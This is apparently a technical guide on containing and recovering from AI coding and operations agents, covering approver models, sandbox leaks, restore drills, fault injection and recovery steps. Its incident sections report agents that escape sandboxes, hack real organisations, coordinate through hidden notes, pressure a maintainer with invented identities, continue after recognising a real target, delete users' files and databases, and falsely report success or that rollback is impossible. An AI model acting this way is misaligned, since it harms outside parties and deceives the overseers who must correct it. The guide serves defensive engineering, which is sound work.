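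A cheaper alternative would be to have a model read the script and predict what it will do. Wu and colleagues tested this on YoloFS-Ext, along with several other combinations of evidence:

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks harmed | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
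| The same, with observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects without the changed text | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| Command and observed effects, no conversation | 1.0% | 0% |

Predictions prevented harm about as well as observation did, since the difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks versus eight. But predictions left the approver so unsure that it blocked most of the harmless twins, including every one whose tool was a compiled program that the predicting model couldn't read. If a person had to resolve those blocks, more than half of the harmless commands would cause false alarms, and the person would soon go back to approving everything.

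The last row suggests that the conversation distracts the approver, but this probably depends on the tasks. In YoloFS-Ext, the harm is always the loss of a file the user never mentioned, so an approver can do well by distrusting any such loss. In the account-removal task, the purpose is to delete 1,200 rows, and an approver who hadn't seen the request couldn't judge whether the deletion was right.

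Evidence doesn't make up for a poor approver either. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker model as the approver, showing it the observed effects reduced its false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm was higher with them (33.3%) than without (25.5%).

### Who should undo a mistake

YoloFS records mostly the same file changes as CAPER, but shows them to the agent after each command and relies on it to undo anything wrong. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous task runs, and only three of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, of which 33 ended in harm. Undoing also interfered with the work. The agent completed 22.5% of the dangerous tasks without harm using YoloFS, and 60.8% using CAPER, which rolls back only the offending command and gives the reason.

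The comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS. Wu and colleagues reproduced its summaries and undo commands, but judged the files before the user's final review, when the user is supposed to catch what the agent missed. They also blocked nothing, whereas the real YoloFS can ask the user before a program reads a secret. The result is good evidence against letting the agent that proposed a command be the only judge of it, but weak evidence about how well YoloFS works with an attentive user.

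### Time, cost and limits

CAPER's approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, about the same as without the effects report. The sandbox added roughly half a second when the approver allowed a command and a second and a half when it blocked one. Together, the approver and sandbox took around 40 seconds per SABER task, which had about ten commands. The agent and approver together cost 1.9 cents per task, compared with 0.6 cents for the agent without an approver. These were small projects, and copying and scanning a large one would take longer.

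The main runs used a single agent model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and each system attempted each task once. The gap on YoloFS-Ext is too large to be luck, but smaller differences could change with another agent or a second run. Nobody in these tests tried to fool CAPER, but an attacker could write a tool that behaves well when it detects tracing, print text meant to persuade the approver, or spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless. CAPER also judges only shell commands, and it cannot undo an effect that leaves the sandbox during the trial run.

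The databases in these tests were files inside the container. With the network off, an agent can't reach a separate database server. A company that wanted this kind of check for the account-removal task could let the sandbox reach only a database branch. But restoring the container wouldn't restore the branch, so each block would have to reset both.

### What to commit and what to send to a person

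Each request an operator sends to a person makes the next one less likely to get proper attention, so operators should aim to ask rarely and supply good evidence when they do.

| Decision | Changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commit automatically | Changes that the operator can recover, within the request and below a size limit, such as edits to project files or a few test rows | A complete effects report and an approver model separate from the agent |
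| Batch for review | Recoverable changes that are large or unexpected, and small compensable actions such as a refundable purchase | A list of net changes at the end of the task, with the unexpected ones first |
| Ask a named person | Irreversible actions; bulk changes to production data; changes to permissions, backups or retention; anything nobody has classified | Counts, examples, the means of undoing it and the deadline for doing so |

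The boundaries in this table are a judgement, and no experiment has tested them as a set. They do match what developers want in one respect: 65% of those whom Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. A procedure for applying them could look like this:

1. Run the work on a private copy, hold the external effects and produce a list of everything that changed or is waiting.
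2. Apply fixed rules first. If a change belongs in the last row of the table, send it to the named person even if a model considers it safe.
3. Let the approver model judge the rest. If it blocks something, return the reason to the agent. After several blocks, stop and ask a person. Claude Code does this after three in a row or 20 in a session.
4. Keep each batch short enough to read. In the same survey, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review.
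5. Let the reviewer reject either the single action or the whole approach, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. Otherwise the agent may try the same thing with a different command.
6. Check the live data again, commit exactly what the reviewer approved, and record who approved it and on what evidence.

The person named to approve a permanent change should be responsible for the data and have the authority to refuse. The agent's user is often a poor choice because they want the task finished.

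In the account-removal task, the agent can find the accounts, delete them on a branch and draft the emails without asking anyone. Changing the retention setting needs separate approval from whoever is responsible for the backups, because the original request covered removing accounts, not how long to keep old data. The agent can ask the owner of the customer records to approve the deletion, cancellations and emails together, since all three depend on the same list. The owner needs to know how the agent defined "inactive", how many of the accounts are still paying, and that nobody can recall the emails, so asking only "Delete 1,200 rows?" would not be enough.

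The owner should also check a random sample of the accounts. If 5% of the 1,200 are wrong, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^20), and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. For each account, the owner should look at data the agent's query didn't use, such as recent invoices or access through another program.

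## Where isolation fails to prevent real effects

An approver can refuse a change only while it is still private. Sometimes an agent affects real systems during the trial, before the approver has decided, and some mistakes become permanent even though every safeguard works as designed. The table lists seven causes, with a sign of each and a way to deal with it.

| Cause | How it shows | What to do |
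|---|---|---|
| An outbound connection left open | A request from inside the sandbox gets an answer from a public address | Block outgoing traffic by default with a firewall the agent can't change, and try to get out before each run |
| Live credentials in the sandbox | A provider's log contains calls from the sandbox | Issue keys that work only on test accounts |
| Resources shared with production | Production queues, caches or error counts change during a trial | Give tests their own accounts, queues and caches |
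| Secrets read and passed on | Someone uses a decoy key that exists only in the sandbox | Keep real secrets out, and replace any that the agent could have read |
| A trial that behaves differently from the real run | The two lists of changes don't match | Commit the trial's own result, or stop at the first mismatch |
| Other people acting on a change before anyone compensates for it | Downloads, replies or orders that depend on the change | Hold the effect for longer, and record who received it |
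| A faithful commit of a wrong decision | No technical sign, though a customer may complain | Check the decision against data the agent didn't use, and delay permanent deletion |

### Connections and shared services

A sandbox without a direct internet connection may still have an indirect one. Coding agents often need to install software packages, so operators let them contact a package server. Wu and colleagues, whose CAPER system switches the network off during trial runs, argue that access to approved package registries would not interfere with rollback, because whatever a registry returns lands in the container and CAPER can discard it. This is true of downloads, but a request can also carry data out, and public registries accept uploads. A package server also has its own internet connection and may have security flaws.

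An operator therefore has to check what each permitted service can reach. Suppose the sandbox in the account-removal task can't contact the mail service but can add jobs to a queue that the test and production systems share. When the agent tests its email step, it adds 1,200 jobs to the queue, and a production program picks them up and sends the emails. The firewall has worked correctly, since the agent sent only permitted messages to the queue. The company needs a separate test queue with nothing attached that can send real mail.

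### Live keys and real addresses in the copy

A database branch contains everything in the original, which may include live keys. If the company stores the key for its payment provider in a settings table, an agent that tests cancellations by running the company's software on the branch will cancel real subscriptions. The branch also contains customers' email addresses, so the software could email real customers.

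Before the agent gets access, the company should replace the key with one for the provider's test mode and the addresses with ones it controls. This makes the trial slightly less realistic. For example, the agent can no longer tell from an address that an account belongs to a large client.

Secrets can leave a sandbox even when its network is closed. The harness sends the result of each tool call to the language model, which usually runs on another company's servers, so a command that prints a password discloses it to that company. A decoy key helps detect leaks because no legitimate program uses it, so any use is suspicious. But a decoy can't reveal a leak that nobody has exploited yet, so after an incident the operator should replace every real key the agent could have read. At PocketOS, that would have included the token in the unrelated file.

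### When the real run differs from the trial

CAPER keeps the result of the trial, but a company whose database product can't merge branches has to run the deletion again on the live data.

Suppose the agent's script queries the billing service about each account and deletes the account only if the response shows no unpaid invoices. During the trial the network is off, so every request fails and the script skips every account. The effects report is empty, so the approver sees no reason to object. In the real run, the billing service responds, and the script deletes 1,200 accounts that nobody has reviewed. A stand-in for the billing service, with realistic responses, would have exposed the deletions during the trial. The real transaction should also roll back if it deletes any account that wasn't on the trial's list.

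A commit can also go as planned and still be wrong. If the owner approves a list based on a mistaken definition of "inactive", no log will contain an error. The company may first learn of the mistake when a customer who uses the service only for quarterly reports finds three months later that the account is gone. The company should keep what it needs to restore the accounts for at least that long, if its privacy rules allow it.

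### Anthropic's three incidents

In July and August 2026, AI developers and testers disclosed several incidents in which agents reached real systems. Most happened in cybersecurity tests, where agents were assigned to break into computers and the testers had switched off safeguards that customers normally get. These incidents are good evidence of how containment fails, but not of how often an agent doing office work would cause similar harm.

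Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment, provided by an outside partner, Irregular, did have access. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and neither noticed until late July, although the earliest incidents were in April.

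The effects differed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In four runs, it obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a package with hidden malicious code on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages. The code sent that company's credentials to Claude, which used them to get further into its systems.
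- An internal research model couldn't reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

PyPI's security system removed the package automatically, which prevented further installations but couldn't undo anything on the 15 systems that had already run the code. The affected companies can replace stolen credentials but can't reverse the model's access to their data. Two of the three organisations learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them, and Anthropic hadn't yet reached the third when it published its account. An organisation can't start repairs until it knows about an intrusion, and some of the logs it needs may expire in the meantime.

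Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing past runs. It has since promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on the companies that supply its test environments. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also mentions organisational changes and a temporary halt in training.

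Of the 141,006 runs in the review, six led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. This rate is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report how many of all the runs had an open connection and a reason for the model to use it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, each agent worked in its own container without direct internet access. To install packages, the containers used Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted and that could download from the internet. Many containers logged in to it with the same credential.

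In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on this server, and on 26 May some used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the agents' activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents overloaded the server on 4 July, and OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

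Like a rollback, the rebuild erased the notes and closed the routes that OpenAI knew about, but the new server still had other flaws, and some agents still had tasks they couldn't complete. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings. OpenAI partly accepts this criticism, conceding in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that, in hindsight, some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

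The most serious effects were at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Between 10 and 13 July, agents found credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. They combined the credentials with flaws in the platform's systems to run code on 41 of its production dataset server workers, download four private code repositories and copy some private data to public pages.

OpenAI could repair its own systems by rebuilding them, and Hugging Face could replace its credentials. A change that agents proposed to one of Hugging Face's private repositories never reached production. But the leak of the copied code and data can't be reversed. Cleaning up was also harder than restoring a clean server, because on 19 July agents using a different model found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access.

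OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these tests never joined the exchange.

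The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. They had already figured out how to produce correct answers, but they believed the program would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand transcripts. The transcripts were so long that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was redacted without a note. The totals are therefore estimates, but the evidence that hundreds of agents coordinated is strong.

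OpenAI has removed the package server from this research environment and now requires virtual-machine sandboxes with two separate layers of network control. It also uses models to monitor the agents' written reasoning. When the most severe alerts go off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The claim is plausible, but the test was favourable because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the same incident.

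### AISI's tests on the open internet

According to Scientific American, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access, and none of them broke out of its sandboxes. AISI expected the agents to stay within the intended scope of the test, but some went outside it between 25 and 28 July 2026.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. Other actions included sending malicious files to real people and planting hidden instructions for AI coding systems.

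The maintainer rejected the code, so there was nothing to remove from the project. AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and mentions no known real-world harm. But restoring the sandbox would not have removed the messages people had already received, or the accounts and materials the agents left online, which later agents could have used.

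AISI declared a security incident, contained it within about an hour of discovering it and began a full investigation.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, far higher than Anthropic's one in 23,500. But AISI gave every agent a working connection and a hacking task, and it counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful intrusions. The difference in rates therefore doesn't mean that AISI's agents were thousands of times more dangerous.

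A second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day, 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Some of the attempts in the two disclosures succeeded, presumably in the second organisation's tests, since none of the attempts AISI disclosed did.

### Accidents and actions against limits

A connection left open by mistake needs a different remedy from an agent that breaks out of its sandbox. The agents in these incidents also differed in how they reacted when they had reason to think they had gone too far.

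| Agents | Route to real systems | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Connection open by mistake | Recognised in all four runs that the target was real, and continued |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | Connection open by mistake | Suspected that the internet was real, then decided it was a simulation |
| Anthropic's internal model | Connection open by mistake | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |
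| OpenAI's agents | Broke through a closed boundary | Some recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway, while others refused |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test | Connection open on purpose | Acted outside the test's scope, though it is unclear whether Mythos 5 knew that the people were real |

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. That fairly describes how the models reached the internet. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because the open connection doesn't explain why that model continued after recognising that the company was real. In two of the four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

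Anthropic's newest model was the only one that stopped. This may be a sign of progress, but each model faced a different scenario, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

An operator can catch an open connection by testing the boundary before a run. This wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents exploited flaws that nobody knew about. A second, independent barrier helps in that case. If each barrier fails in one run in 1,000, both fail together in one run in a million. But a shared server or credential can make both fail at once. The calculation also holds only if each run starts afresh. OpenAI's agents passed on what they had discovered, so one success made the next much easier.

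Instructions can help keep an agent in scope, but they don't block its actions. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had stated clearly which systems were in scope. But some agents ignore clear limits. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports an earlier set of AISI cybersecurity tests in which every model sometimes took an action that was out of scope or explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

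A false instruction can be worse than none, as when the Claude models were told that there was no internet and so had a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation. Operators should describe the environment accurately and tell the agent to stop and report if it reaches anything outside the listed systems.

### The case against closing everything

A fully closed sandbox would have prevented many of these effects, but some of the 290 reports showed that it also prevents useful work. Zhong and colleagues also compared the sandboxes of six major coding harnesses. Three had the sandbox off by default, two had it on by default but could offer to rerun a failed command without it, and one had no sandbox. Repeated offers to bypass the sandbox lead people to switch it off altogether, so a slightly more permissive one that they keep using may protect them better.

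Closing the network can also give an agent a reason to look for a way out. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It spent a long time looking for a solution and, although nobody had asked it to hack anything, tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through the package server.

The same pattern appeared in the July tests. There were 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent in a closed sandbox therefore needs an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to do this by rewarding them for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

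Another reason for testers to want an open sandbox is that an agent may behave differently when it thinks nothing is real. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. Testers can't learn from a closed sandbox how a model would act if it believed the systems were real.

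Omitting the normal safeguards also changes test results. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Tests without them help establish what a model can do, but they probably exaggerate what it would do for a customer. Operators who want to predict live behaviour should test the same model, harness and instructions that they will run in production.

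An operator can choose from several levels of access between a closed sandbox and the open internet:

| Access | What it allows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Work on files and programs in the sandbox | Tasks that need outside data fail |
| Stand-ins for outside services | Trial emails, payments and cancellations | The real service may respond differently |
| Stored copies of web pages and packages | Reading and installing known material | The storage service may itself have internet access |
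| A short list of live addresses | Current data from chosen services | The agent may upload data or change something there |
| Open internet | Almost everything | The agent may affect people who never agreed to take part |

OpenAI has moved its high-risk research work to the third level, where agents can use only stored internet content, and only when a task needs it. This is sensible for models that can find unknown flaws, as long as they can't use the storage service as another way out of the sandbox.

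The second level is enough for the account-removal task. The agent can send its 1,200 emails to a fake mail server and cancel subscriptions in the payment provider's test mode, so the approver can read the messages and count the cancellations. The trial won't show which addresses no longer work or how the provider handles a customer with a disputed payment. The company can find and handle those cases after approval by releasing the real actions a few at a time, which is safer than giving the agent a live connection during the trial.

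## Testing the safeguards and recovering from permanent changes

Before a company lets an agent's actions reach real customers, even a few at a time, it should test whether it can reverse them. A backup that nobody has restored may be empty or incomplete, and a retry rule that works when a payment request fails may charge a customer twice when the request succeeds but the reply is lost.

### Restore drills

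A *restore drill* is a rehearsal in which the operator rebuilds a system from its backup as though the original were gone. The agent must have no access to that backup, unlike the ones PocketOS kept inside the volume that its agent deleted. For the account-removal task, a drill could go like this:

1. Log in with the agent's credentials and try to delete a dummy backup. Then try to shorten the period for which the company keeps backups. The storage service should refuse both.
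2. Restore the newest real backup to a separate server, using only passwords and instructions that would still be available if production were gone.
3. Before starting the company's software on the copy, disconnect it from the mail service and the payment provider. The copy's outbox is as old as the backup, so it may list emails as waiting that the relay has since sent, and the relay would send them again.
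4. Compare row counts, balances and a sample of records with the live database. A restore can finish without an error even though the backup never included one of the tables.
5. Practise the most likely repair, which is copying deleted accounts and their linked records back without disturbing anything else.
6. Record the age of the newest restored data and how long the whole exercise took.

The operator may have to restore more than data. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the rollback procedure and keeping, among other things, the earlier configuration, the versions of tools and APIs, and any migration steps. If the agent has persistent memory, the operator may need a snapshot of that too.

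An undo file, which records the original state or the exact operation that would restore it, is a simple aid to recovery. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends using an ordinary script instead of an agent for critical tasks such as deleting dormant accounts. Such a script can save the undo file before it changes anything. The company can rehearse with ten test accounts, and should store the file where the agent can't alter it.

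Tests of safeguards need isolation too. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to clean up temporary files. Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete his home directory. The script refused, but the test's own cleanup step reused the variable that held the home directory's location and deleted the directory. Guillemot had no daily backup, though he reconstructed most of his data from Git, session logs and other sources.

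### Recovery point and recovery time

A drill measures two things. The *recovery point* is the latest moment to which the operator can restore the data, so anything newer is lost unless another source has it. The *recovery time* is how long it takes from the failure until the system works correctly again. Suppose the agent deletes the wrong 1,200 accounts:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00 a.m. | The company backs up its database |
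| 3:00 p.m. | The agent deletes the accounts |
| 4:30 p.m. | A customer complains, and someone notices the deletion |
| 4:45 p.m. | The company has stopped the agent and saved the logs |
| 5:45 p.m. | A restored copy is ready on a separate server |
| 6:00 p.m. | The accounts are back in the live database |

The recovery point is 2 a.m., so the company loses 13 hours of changes to those accounts. The recovery time is three hours, half of which passed before anyone noticed the deletion. Restoring the copy twice as fast would save 30 minutes, while an alert for any deletion of more than 100 accounts could save nearly 90 minutes.

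The company can improve the recovery point by continuously copying the database's write-ahead log to storage the agent can't reach. After the deletion, it loads the 2 a.m. backup and replays the log up to 2:59 p.m., which loses only a minute of changes but makes the restore take longer. A replica, a second server that immediately repeats every change, doesn't help with this kind of mistake because it repeats the deletion too.

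Papers on research prototypes often report only rollback speed. Chen and colleagues measured a median rollback time of 4.17 milliseconds for Cordon over 15 trials, but they also timed the whole recovery, from the failed step to a check that work could resume, and counted the file differences that remained. An operator should record all three measurements in a drill.

### Injecting faults

*Fault injection* means causing a failure on purpose to see how a system handles it. When an agent calls an external service, the timing of the failure matters most, because the program sees the same timeout whether or not the service has acted. The operator can try the following faults in the provider's test mode or on a stand-in:

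| Fault | What the tester does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Stops the program before the request reaches the service | The action happens once, after the restart |
| After the action, before the reply | Lets the service act, then drops its reply | The action happens once, and the company's records show it as done |
| Timeout with a late effect | Holds the request until the program has given up and retried | The action happens once |
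| Duplicate | Delivers the same request twice | The action happens once |
| During compensation | Stops the program after it has set up a replacement subscription but before it records this | The customer has one subscription, not two |
| None | Sends a valid, approved action | The action goes through |

The last row is necessary because a safeguard that blocks everything would pass every other test. The valid actions should include unusual ones, such as a large deletion that the owner has approved.

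Testing only the second row can make a strong model look safer than it is. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services, including billing and email. When a reply was lost, the strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked what had happened before retrying. When the first request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, the figure was 74%.

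Li proves that checking before retrying can't prevent every duplicate unless there is a known limit on how late a request can take effect. Until a delayed request takes effect, it looks the same to the agent as a lost one. An agent that eventually retries lost requests will therefore also retry a delayed one if the delay is long enough.

Idempotency keys can prevent retries from duplicating actions. When Li made every action accept one, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first attempt or changed it on the retry, so the operator should test for both mistakes.

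A test's result also depends on the action chosen. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested three kinds of action with lost and delayed replies. Runtimes without protection against repeats duplicated every alert and every ticket update, but never a change to a case's status, because the target checked the old status and rejected the second request. Cancelling a subscription twice usually has no extra effect either, so a charge or an email is a better test of that protection.

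Preventing duplicates doesn't tell the company whether an action took effect. In another of Xu's tests, the runtime crashed just after an action took effect. With keys and a saved record of each attempt, it never repeated the action. But when Xu switched off the step that checks the target for the outcome, the outcome stayed unknown in all 100 trials. The complete runtime resolved every one, but ran at about a seventh of the speed of the least protected version. When Xu made it fail to save its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. These results come from a preprint by a single author, who also built the runtime and the target.

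The agent's own report is a poor way to score these tests, because agents in Li's runs reported success in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated something. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), another fault-injection benchmark, also scores runs from the service's stored records, and its designers first checked the scoring on cases with known answers. An operator can check a test's scoring in the same way, by planting one duplicate charge and confirming that the test detects it.

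Operators can do some of this testing with MCP-Injector, a program from *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) that sits between an agent and its tools and delays or garbles replies. Its faults follow a repeatable schedule, so operators can rerun the same test after changing the model or the harness. When it garbles a reply, it has already forwarded the call to the server, where the call can take effect, so operators should connect it to a test server.

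### How to read a clean result

Suppose a safeguard has to stop 500 emails and none gets out, as in the Atomix test. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 2.5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For 500 trials, this gives about 0.74%, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. The 3/n rule gives 0.6% because it is a rougher, one-sided limit.

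| Trials without a leak | Upper limit on the leak rate | Possible leaks per 10,000 such actions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.8% | 1,684 |
| 100 | 3.6% | 362 |
| 500 | 0.74% | 74 |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 37 |
| 36,900 | 0.01% | 1 |

If a safeguard has to stop 10,000 actions a day, 500 trials without a leak are consistent with up to 74 leaks a day, though the true number may be zero. If a company sends 10,000 emails a day but the safeguard should stop only 100 of them, the limit is less than one leak a day.

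The number of trials can also be misleading. If nearly all of a company's failures are timeouts, the relevant figure is the 3.6% limit from the 100 Atomix trials that tested timeouts.

Repeated cases are a bigger problem. Xu's complete runtime let through all 1,000 valid actions, which suggests that it wrongly blocks at most 0.37% of such actions. But those trials reused only six cases. If each case gives the same result every time, there were effectively six trials, and the upper limit is 46%. The appropriate limit is somewhere between the two.

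The calculation also assumes that live use resembles the test, and it may not. Testers inject the faults they have thought of, often one at a time, into clean data on a lightly loaded machine. Mohammadi and colleagues ran the program that coordinates Atomix's agents in a single process, whereas a large company may spread this work over several servers that can lose contact with one another. The company may also switch to a new model after the test. Whenever it changes the safeguard, even to fix a leak, the earlier trials no longer count, because they tested different software.

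Replaying recorded live requests against test services makes the test cases more realistic. After launch, the company can keep comparing what it approved with the provider's records, and increase the volume only while the two match.

### The recovery procedure

If an agent makes a harmful change despite these tests, the order of the response steps matters, because some repairs destroy evidence and others are pointless while the agent is still running.

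1. *Stop the agent.* Pause its machine instead of deleting it, since its files and memory are evidence. Also stop any processes it started, the outbox relay, and scheduled jobs such as the nightly cleanup. Requests already on their way may still take effect, so check again later.
2. *Revoke its credentials.* Include every key that the agent could read, and end its open sessions, which may outlast a password change. First make sure that the people doing the repair have their own access.
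3. *Preserve the logs.* Copy the agent's conversation, its tool calls and the records of the database and providers to separate storage. Suspend any rule that deletes old logs or backups, and take a snapshot of the damaged system. If the agent deleted files from a disk, stop using that disk, because new files may overwrite the old contents.
4. *Check the damage independently.* Compare the live system with the backup, and check each outside service's own records.
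5. *Restore to just before the change.* Do this on a separate server, so that a failed restore doesn't make things worse.
6. *Replay the good writes made since.* Leave out the agent's changes and anything that followed from them.
7. *Compensate outside parties.* Withdraw cancellations, refund charges, send corrections, and tell people what happened. Anyone who can still limit the harm, for example by changing a leaked password, should hear about it much earlier.

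The independent check should also consider causes other than the agent. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a team that first read all its automated database workflows and found that the production workflow could run only two safe commands. An agent session had caused the wipe after picking up the production database's address from a settings file. If an automated job had been responsible, stopping the agent wouldn't have prevented a second wipe.

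Vanlightly argues that recovery shouldn't depend on the agent, because the misunderstanding that caused the damage can also spoil the repair. An agent can still help search logs, but a person should check its findings and decide what to restore.

That decision includes what state to aim for, as *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out. Suppose 30 of the 1,200 customers noticed at 4 p.m. that their accounts were gone and signed up again. Restoring the old accounts exactly would leave each of these customers with two accounts, so the company should merge the old account with the new one.

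Replaying the good writes is easier if the company copies the missing accounts back into the live database, because other customers' orders since 3 p.m. are already there. If it replaces the whole database with the 2:59 p.m. copy, it has to replay all those orders, with outgoing messages switched off so nobody gets a second confirmation. Either way, some writes will be missing from the database log. For example, if the payment provider reported a payment at 3:30 p.m. for a deleted account, the company's software probably rejected it, so the company has to look for the payment in the software's error log or the provider's records.

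### What recovery achieved in four incidents

| Incident | Result of the recovery | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Checkpoints reversed the deletion | The customer and a company spokesperson |
| Supabase database, July 2026 | Most of the content recovered or rebuilt | One developer's Reddit post |
| 48,218 files, reported in September 2026 | Unknown | One developer's Reddit post, since deleted |
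| Swedish television edit, reported in October 2026 | Raw footage survived, but editors have to start again | The broadcaster confirms the loss, and anonymous sources blame an agent |

Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent had hallucinated this, and that the company had since made it search Replit's documentation for more accurate information. That should help, but a customer in the same position should still try the rollback or ask Replit's staff, whatever the agent says.

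In the Supabase incident, the agent reported the damage itself. The developer had given Claude Opus 5 direct access to a personal website's live database, hosted on Supabase. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that the agent ran a Prisma command that wiped this database because the agent had named it as the shadow database, the mistake Madden warns about.

The reset affected all 22 tables. Prisma then began rebuilding them from outdated migrations that didn't include two of the tables, so those two disappeared entirely. A folder of migrations therefore can't replace a backup, even for restoring a database's structure. The developer had backups and found other data elsewhere, and the AI Incident Database lists most of the content as recovered or rebuilt.

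Claude Code deleted 48,218 files belonging to a developer who had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The test copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location, in this case the live files. The agent followed the junctions when it cleaned up the copy, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The deletion also destroyed the contents and history that Git had stored, so Git could still list thousands of filenames but couldn't restore the files. Commenters suggested recovery software and Windows' shadow copies, but it is unclear whether the developer tried either.

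It isn't certain that an agent caused the loss of the television edit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent with access to the production company's server had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge*. The broadcaster, TV4, first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4's programme director then denied that an agent had acted independently, and that TV4 later blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private.

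The failed backup is less disputed, since the programme director called it the main problem. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the premiere has moved from 22 November to an unspecified date in 2027. One of Aftonbladet's sources put the loss at several hundred days of work. A test restore might have revealed the fault before the edit was lost.

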